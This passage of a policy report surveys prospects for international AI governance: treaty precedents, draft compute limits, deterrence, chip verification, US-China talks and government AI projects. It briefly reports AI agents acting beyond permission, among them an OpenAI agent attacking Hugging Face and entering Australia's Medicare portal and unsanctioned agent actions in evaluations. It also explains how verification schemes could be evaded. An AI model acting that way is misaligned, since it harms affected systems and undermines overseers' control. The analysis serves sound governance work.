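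The ban on chemical weapons has worked better. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 set up an inspectorate, which had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Inspections on this scale are unusual outside nuclear arms control. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only one other major non-nuclear arms agreement since the Second World War that required verification, a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned.

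### The unfinished pandemic agreement

After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments revised the World Health Organization's rules on reporting disease within two years. Their response to COVID-19 has been more ambitious and much slower. They agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement gives the WHO no direct power to enforce it, and the United States is not taking part.

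It also has no legal force yet. Negotiators left the hardest question to an annex, which would require countries to share samples of dangerous pathogens and set rules for access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. Participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their production in a pandemic, according to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026). Poorer countries want a guaranteed share in return for their samples, while rich countries want to protect their pharmaceutical industries.

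The talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex missed their deadline of May 2026, and the World Health Assembly extended them for up to a year. In November, the members reaffirmed their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). According to PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas, countries cannot sign the main agreement until they adopt the annex. Sixty of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

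Governments moved faster when they again amended the existing International Health Regulations. They approved changes in June 2024 that took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not opted out. A future AI treaty could copy this procedure, letting members update technical limits without each having to ratify every change.

### Five conditions for an agreement

The Option Space compared several of these cases and proposed five conditions that make a shock more likely to lead to an international agreement. The table applies them to three earlier cases and to AI in December 2026.

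| Condition | Chernobyl | Ozone | COVID-19 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Probable | Disputed | Partly |
| Cross-border harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slight so far |
| Aligned politics | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| An available solution | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Of the conditions that helped earlier agreements form, suitable institutions are the one AI lacks most. No existing body has both deep technical knowledge of AI and enough trust from rival states to bring them together and draft a treaty. Many forums discuss AI, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important ones. Without an agreed forum, governments might spend months after an accident deciding where to negotiate.

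The evidence is mixed on how easily AI accidents can be attributed. OpenAI confirmed its role in the attack on Hugging Face within ten days, much sooner than the Soviet Union admitted what had happened at Sverdlovsk. But people still disagreed about whether to blame careless management or a problem that every laboratory shares. The causes of a larger accident, such as a failure of financial markets, could be harder to determine. A government might also hide an accident in its own laboratory.

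AI has so far caused little harm across borders. An agent from OpenAI, an American company, entered the Australian government's Medicare portal, but nobody has found that it harmed patients. Much greater harm is possible because software can cross borders in seconds, but that risk will help negotiations only if governments believe in it before the harm occurs.

Political conditions are mostly unfavourable because the United States and China each see a lead in AI as a source of power. They agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue, which makes the score slightly better than it would have been a year earlier. Some leading laboratories also support a joint slowdown, but an AI company that slows down has no substitute of equal value to sell, whereas DuPont had another product.

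The last condition has a legal part and a technical part. For the legal part, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides draft treaty articles that negotiators could start from. But *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that governments have not agreed on any red line for uncontrollable AI. For the technical part, nobody can yet offer a superintelligence known to be safe, so for now a treaty would have to restrict the technology rather than replace it with a safe version.

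The conditions are a useful checklist but a poor basis for prediction. The Option Space calls them a rough map and says they overlap, and a few well-known cases cannot show which of the five matter most. States signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, so attribution does not need to be certain. States also agreed on treaties for Antarctica in 1959 and outer space in 1967 without a disaster happening first.

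Aligned politics is the strongest candidate for an essential condition, because it is the clearest difference between COVID-19 and the two successes. But this reasoning can become circular, because it is easy to infer from an agreement that the politics must have been favourable. Reagan's support for the Montreal Protocol, for example, would have been hard to predict in 1981.

### Banning what people want

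A simpler explanation is that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. In the discussion of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Kaj Sotala attributed this idea to Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studied large-scale risks at Oxford. The examples were human cloning, chemical weapons, which had become less useful in modern war, and CFCs, which had good substitutes. Sotala was recalling a remark from memory, not citing a published result.

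Countries have tended to give up weapons they had little use for. The United States gave up germ weapons after deciding that it hardly needed them, and the Soviet Union broke the ban on them because it still wanted them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main exception, since many countries had reasons to want a bomb. The superpowers backed the treaty, but they had exempted themselves from giving up their own nuclear weapons.

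By this test, AI looks very hard to restrict, because companies, armies and ordinary users all want more capable systems. Almost nobody wants a system that escapes human control, though, so a ban on uncontrollable AI might win support much more easily than a ban on powerful AI. But uncontrollable systems are hard to tell apart from other powerful ones. If developers cannot show which powerful systems will stay under control, a ban on uncontrollable AI would also have to cover many systems that people want.

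### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for governing AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) object in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI differs from nuclear technology in three important ways.

First, AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, so governments could restrict nuclear material without disrupting most of the economy. The same AI model can write advertisements, find security flaws and help design drugs. An agreement on AI would have to restrict dangerous systems without taking away a tool that businesses use every day.

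Second, the spread of AI is harder to control than the spread of nuclear weapons. A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and the IAEA can account for both. The closest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. One company in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, but smugglers have still moved large numbers into China. Chips also don't emit radiation that could help inspectors find them. And anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, which is not possible with a stolen bomb.

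Third, Horowitz and Kahn argue that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They concede that superintelligence might be an exception, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. The people most worried about alignment risk are concerned with superintelligence in particular.

These objections are strongest against an attempt to control all AI. A treaty on the largest training runs would leave most uses alone and could rely on monitoring chips and data centres, at least while frontier development needs so many of them. Baker thinks that states could make checking compliance no harder than the problems they have already managed with nuclear weapons, if they focus on hardware and prepare early. Falling training costs would weaken such a treaty over time.

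Gradual progress also helps negotiators. Countries that agreed not to go beyond a certain level could keep the systems they already had, much as the nuclear powers kept their bombs under the NPT. But a lagging country might then see the agreement as another Baruch Plan, meant to preserve the leader's advantage, unless it got something in return.

Hatz's review identifies two further differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI, so a treaty would have to bind firms that may resist their own governments. There is also less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. But the superpowers built most of their weapons after Hiroshima, and they didn't sign their first treaty limiting tests until 18 years later, after a crisis that could have killed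 millions of people.

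## Prospects for an international agreement on AI

Without waiting for a crisis, several groups have proposed terms for an international agreement on AI. The most detailed draft would stop frontier AI development in every country that joined. Other proposals would slow it or let it continue until an agreed sign of danger appeared.

### Halt, slow down or wait for a trigger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations so that inspectors could monitor them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used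 about 20 times the upper limit to train GPT-4, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models considered safe.

Members would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into registered facilities. Running continuously, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster of that size could not break the ban quickly. The draft forbids research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI's researchers think these measures would be technically sufficient if states adopted them today, but they accept that the political will does not exist.

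Other proposals would slow AI development instead of halting it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research called his best case Plan A. In it, an international agreement ends most of the race and gives developers perhaps ten more years to invest heavily in safety and security. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, used the same name for its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. A slowdown would require states to give up less than a halt would, but it is harder to check. Inspectors would have to judge which training runs are safe enough to allow, instead of only establishing that no large run is taking place.

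States that doubt the danger might still sign a treaty whose limits begin only once the danger is clear. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed one in *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* (2024). National AI safety institutes would test the leading models, and if these came too close to escaping human control, every member would halt unsafe training on its territory. Members would give up little at first, but the country in the lead would later have the most to lose by admitting that its model had reached that point.

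A list of specific events would leave less room for argument than a level of risk. Gomez and colleagues take this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

### Deterrence instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats of sabotage, rather than promises, to keep states from building superintelligence. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence first, since the rival might either dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. A threatened state would spy on the project, then sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks, and bomb its data centres if nothing else worked. They conclude that no state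 would make the attempt if it expected this response.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a situation in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. MAIM would require no treaty. States would make their threats clear, build data centres away from cities, and allow enough transparency to prevent an attack by mistake.

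*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) objects to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) on the grounds that states cannot see their rivals' progress well enough, and that AI development has no obvious red line at which to attack. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak, because nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a country that has so far only done research. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, 2025) replies that deterrence has worked before without sharp red lines.

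Supporters of deterring AI development through threats of sabotage most want to prevent developers from handing AI research over to AI. Anthropic already uses AI to speed up its research, and no state is known to have sabotaged a laboratory in response. Either this use of AI falls short of what would trigger sabotage, or no state is enforcing the limit. Deterrence needs much of the same monitoring as a treaty, because a state that could tell exactly when to strike could probably also tell whether a rival was complying with a treaty.

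### Checking that others comply

Mauricio Baker, who wrote the 2023 study of nuclear verification, later co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which describes six largely independent ways to oversee large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people. Some of the technology does not exist yet, and some has never been tested against a determined cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes more optimistically that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology.

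| Step | What states could do now | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Trace sales and look for large data centres by satellite | Finding small clusters, and location checks that resist tampering |
| Declare data centres | List sites, owners and chips | Accounting for chips that smugglers have already moved |
| Inspect them | Count chips and confirm that machines are off | Protecting commercial and military secrets |
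| Check what chips compute | Work out the largest run a site could complete | Proving what a run did without revealing the model |
| Protect whistleblowers | Offer legal protection and asylum | Reaching people in closed states |

Large stocks of chips are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can see the buildings and cooling equipment. But a training run of 10^25 operations needs only about 3,200 H100s for three months, and they would draw about 4.5 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory.

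Chips could also help to show where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres, which is close enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai. The method fails if someone has extracted the chip's secret key and is answering from elsewhere.

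Inspectors would compare each country's declaration with manufacturers' sales records, and small gaps would matter. If a country had bought a million H100s and could account for 95% of them, the missing 50,000 could complete 15 training runs of 10^25 operations in three months.

An agreement to shut down large clusters is the easiest kind to verify, because inspectors can count the chips at a declared site and check that they are switched off. If the chips stay on to serve customers, inspectors need to know what the chips are computing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights during training, and that the developer keep a full record of the run. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen segments of the run on trusted machines and check whether the results match the fingerprints. If a developer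 had falsified 5% of the segments, checking 60 random segments would expose this about 95% of the time.

This is harder in practice because chips often give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, both countries would have to trust the checking machines, and no developer wants inspectors to leave with its weights. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, can also be hard to distinguish from serving customers, because much of the work in both consists of generating answers.

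Insiders may reveal secret projects that monitoring instruments fail to detect. Suppose that 500 people work on such a project and each has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is about 92%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance of any report falls to about 22%. The Soviet germ-weapons programme was huge, but most of its secrets stayed hidden until a scientist defected.

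### A limit that weakens every year

Even a perfectly verified limit on training computation would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed had halved about every eight months since 2012, a nearly threefold fall each year. If it fell threefold each year, an ability that took 10^25 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years.

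The uncertainty range for the halving time was five to 14 months. If the computation needed halves every five months, it falls 5.3-fold a year, and after three years the same ability takes about 6.8 × 10^22 operations. The table also shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish the run in 90 days.

| Years later | Threefold fall a year | H100s | Halving every five months | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
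| 0 | 10^25 | 3,200 | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 610 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 360 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 120 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 120 | 6.8 × 10^22 | 22 |

A treaty that fixed its limit at 10^25 would at first cover a fairly small number of well-funded developers. Three years later, a university department could legally train a model as capable as those the treaty was written to prevent. Under MIRI's stricter limit of 10^24, it would take a little over two years, or 17 months at the faster rate, for a legal training run to match what 10^25 had once achieved. Newer chips would reduce the numbers in the table further.

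Negotiators could lower the limit on a schedule, but inspectors would then have to monitor thousands of ordinary offices and laboratories instead of a few large sites. Negotiators could also restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training, as MIRI proposes. This would keep the limit effective for longer, but inspectors would have much more trouble detecting new ideas than counting chips.

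The limit might weaken more slowly than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured progress depends on scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly than earlier estimates suggested. If so, a small hidden cluster would gain less from new methods than a large laboratory would. Halting large training runs might also slow the discovery of new methods. A compute limit would therefore probably gain a few years, and its value depends on how governments and researchers use them.

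### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would have to lead such a treaty, but they are discussing something much more modest. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials think talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The first exchange took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

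Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would happen "by November", while the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue and said "in November" (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

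Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, argues that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed that they would next meet on 27 November. In early December it was still unclear whether that meeting had taken place.

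The incident channel also lacks detail. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel's usefulness will depend largely on the threshold for alerts. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in ten evaluation runs. If every such action set off an alert, officials might soon stop reading the alerts, but a threshold of serious harm would have excluded the attack on Hugging Face.

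A graded system could avoid both problems. Gomez and colleagues tried one out on ten incidents, sorting them into those that required international coordination, those that deserved a lower-level alert, and those that other countries could ignore. They decided that a case of misalignment in an autonomous agent deserved a lower-level alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O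 životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The understanding goes further than the one President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It might prevent an accidental war, but it concerns what armies let AI decide and would not affect how a laboratory trains its models.

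Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it involves senior officials and regular meetings, but a trade dispute could also end it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Earlier talks were also fragile. The Biden administration held only one formal AI dialogue with China, in Geneva in May 2024. That July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

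### The United Nations and the summits

The United Nations includes far more countries but has less influence over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue's first meetings were scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against the appointments.

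On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

Governments have also held a series of summits on AI.

| Summit | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
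| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, signed a broad statement on AI; the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration mainly about sharing AI's benefits |

As more countries joined the summits, the agenda moved away from catastrophic risk. Many governments care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it, and a text that 80 of them can accept is unlikely to limit anyone. The summits have still had practical results. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Barten's treaty would need testing bodies like these. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

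### Whether rivals would hold back

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, thinks global control of AI would fail and would be undesirable even if it worked. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that states would not give up a technology their rivals might use to gain an advantage, and that enforcing a worldwide limit would take surveillance and coercion that could be more dangerous than AI itself. He prefers continued dialogue and norms that can change with the technology.

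Bessent's remarks support the prediction about rivalry. On the day he announced the understanding on military AI, he said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Advocates of a treaty reply that nobody gains an advantage from a system that escapes its builder's control. VOA reports that Wang, who helped devise MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If both governments shared that doubt, they would face an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so the views of China's leaders and scientists matter.

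Some Chinese scientists and officials take the danger from AI seriously. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and several Chinese colleagues joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Chinese government's AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

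China's actions are less reassuring. Its binding rules mostly concern content and users, its government wants AI in most of the economy within a few years, and several of its companies publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. A country that is behind also benefits from any agreement that makes the leader wait, so China could support a pause without fearing AI. Accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres would be better evidence that it takes the risks seriously, but the United States has not asked it to do so.

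The clearest refusal currently comes from the United States. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Thierer's forecast therefore describes the current US government well, but it is weaker evidence of what a later government would do, or what this one would do after a serious accident.

Thierer's worry about surveillance is a weaker objection to a treaty that covers a few dozen huge data centres than to one that covers every cluster of 16 chips. But falling training costs push any treaty towards covering smaller clusters. Someone who shares his worry could still support a strict limit for two or three years, but should become more doubtful the longer it has to last.

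### What middle powers can do alone

Countries without a frontier developer have to govern models made by companies that, according to Schwab and colleagues, they cannot license or tax. They could start by filling gaps in their own laws. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions and found that 11 had at least one provision in each of four areas, including risk assessment and incident reporting, but only five had more than one in every area. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers.

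According to the study, Leicht thinks that middle powers only harm themselves by trying to constrain frontier development, and should regulate how people use AI instead. Regulating use is a suitable response to most present harms, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model that an American or Chinese laboratory kept for its own use.

Middle powers could also build institutions that a later treaty would need. They could agree on what counts as an incident, pool their reports and train inspectors without either superpower's permission. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House analysis concluding that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions can serve as a base. If that is right, these institutions have to be built before the crisis.

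A few of these economies have much more direct power because the chip industry depends on them. They include Taiwan, the Netherlands, and South Korea, which produces most of the high-speed memory that advanced chips use. Together, they could refuse to supply any buyer that did not accept tracking and inspections. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader coalition that would use trade restrictions and joint deterrence against any country pursuing superintelligence, including a superpower.

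The places with the most influence over chips would also lose the most by using it. Semiconductors are South Korea's largest export, and both South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence. The Dutch government has restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China, but it did so under American pressure. No government has yet tried to use the same power against American laboratories.

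## What governments do once they are alarmed

Some people who worry about alignment risk are nervous about governments taking a close interest in AI at all. An alarmed government might be slow to restrain AI but quick to accelerate its development, regulate the wrong thing or take control of the most powerful systems itself.

### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained this worry in 2023 by contrasting two ways of thinking about powerful AI. In the caution frame, AI could endanger everyone, either by forming dangerous aims of its own or because people race to seize power with it. Countries should therefore slow down, agree on standards and build trust. In the competition frame, what matters most is who builds powerful AI first, because that country would make many of the decisions that follow. Countries should therefore invest more at home and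 keep rivals behind.

The same evidence supports either frame, because both assume that AI will be extremely powerful. When Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of security flaws, an official could conclude that nobody should release such a model, or that the United States needed to build a better one before China did. In the LessWrong discussion *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, one commenter thought a government that understood AGI would nationalise the companies or ban the technology. Nationalisation could speed up the work that a ban would stop. To choose between the two frames, officials need evidence about whether the winner of a race could control the AI it built.

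Karnofsky found both frames partly convincing but expected people to overrate competition. He also thought governments find it harder than companies to drop rules and projects that no longer make sense. He wanted governments to hire experts, fund alignment research and find out how far other countries had got, so that they wouldn't race a rival that was nowhere near success.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, using a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead. By February 1958 the US Defense Department had a new agency for advanced research. In July Congress created NASA, and in September it approved money for science teaching and student loans. Congress could move this fast partly because these laws gave money to universities, students and contractors and took little from anyone powerful, whereas a law to slow AI would take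 a lot from powerful companies and give little money to anyone.

Much of the arms race that followed was a response to an exaggerated threat. President Eisenhower had evidence from secret spy flights that the Soviet Union was not far ahead, but he could not publish it. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap". Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

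Sputnik also led indirectly to some restraint. Eisenhower responded by bringing leading scientists into the White House, and they advised him that a ban on nuclear tests would serve American interests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing from late 1958 until September 1961.

People have called at least two events in AI a "Sputnik moment", and in each case a government alarmed by a rival's ability responded by trying to go faster. In 2016 and 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, and in July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In January 2025, Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to DeepSeek's R1 model, and six months later the Trump administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. Both governments had already been moving in this direction, so these events were at most part of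 the reason for the plans.

### A government AI project

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *IV. The Project*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, compares the government's response to AGI with its responses to Covid and the Second World War, when it seemed to ignore the danger and then acted all at once. He expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", a word he put in ironic quotation marks.

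He both expected and wanted this to happen. He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence, and that a comfortable lead over China would give the United States time to be careful. Competing to gain time for caution works only if the United States then slows down, and if its attempt to get ahead doesn't make China race harder.

So far the US government has supported and pressured private companies without merging them. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research at national laboratories. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* relays a comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, but puts the budget at $1 billion, half of it from Japan. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the two earlier projects each cost 0.4% of American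 national income at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

The government has also considered closer ties with the companies, possibly including public shareholdings (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). In November the administration planned to name more than two dozen "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and help them sell abroad, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026).

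The national security agencies have become more involved, as Aschenbrenner expected. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* says the force will coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities, including how companies report incidents. Clayton has already said that "the risk of not being first is high." Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project has up to two years left to come true. Altman has said such a project might be better, but he thought it unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

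### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

Barnett's example of clumsy regulation, the US copyright act of 1998, passed with strong support from both parties. Its ban on bypassing digital locks also applied to researchers, who have to bypass a lock to find out whether it is secure. In 2001 the recording industry threatened the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten over a paper on breaking its music protection, and he withdrew it from a conference, though he presented it later that year. A hasty AI law could repeat this mistake by banning everyone from getting around a model's safeguards, including outside testers who use the same methods as criminals to find flaws.

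Other rules deal with real harms that have little to do with alignment. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Even if every employer complied, the audits wouldn't show whether the model behind a hiring tool pursued the aims its developers intended. The Colorado law that the Justice Department challenged in court also concerned algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Such laws don't make frontier models more dangerous, but they could delay safety rules if legislators came to think they had dealt with AI. They might also give agencies practice in auditing it.

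A rule can also stay in force after the technology it was written for has changed. In 1986 Congress let investigators read emails without a warrant if the messages had been stored for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, and Congress assumed that people had abandoned messages that old. The wording is still in the statute, although investigators have generally obtained warrants since a court ruling in 2010. Compute thresholds for AI could become outdated in a similar way. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, but the extra computation happens after training, so it doesn't count towards a training threshold.

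### Who would control the most powerful systems

A government that took over the leading laboratories could become much more powerful than any AI company, because it also has an army and a police force. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove an old protection against tyranny. People who seize a state have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can stop them if enough refuse. AI systems that replaced the soldiers and officials might not refuse. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, since a system that reliably did what its controllers wanted could help them carry out a coup.

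Secrecy would make a government AI project harder to check. In December 1949, staff at Hanford, a government plutonium plant in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret experiment, and local people did not find out until 1986. A classified AI laboratory could similarly hide a loss of control, and independent researchers would have no access to its models.

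Private companies can at least challenge the government in court, which a government-owned laboratory would be in no position to do. When the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it was the first time it had publicly done this to an American company, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). A federal judge paused the designation, but an appeals court refused to do so in a parallel case.

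Governments can gain a lot of control over AI companies without owning them. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Neither side explained what technical changes had satisfied the government. Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are judging a model's safety or its maker's political loyalty.

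There is also a good case for public control. Leaving superintelligence to companies would concentrate power too, in the hands of unelected executives. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the American left to seize the companies, which he sees as dangerous and as embedding themselves in the security state. A public project could accept delays without losing investors, and it might better protect its models from foreign spies. Governments would also find a treaty easier to carry out if they ran the laboratories it restricted.

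Merging companies would also reduce the number of competitors, which lowers the risk in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. Suppose five companies are racing, they all know one another's capabilities, and their enmity is 0.5. The chance of disaster is 67%. If they merged into two national projects and enmity stayed the same, the chance would fall to 42%. But two states might be more hostile to each other than the companies were. If enmity doubled to 1, the chance of disaster would return to 67%.

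### Between human-level AI and superintelligence

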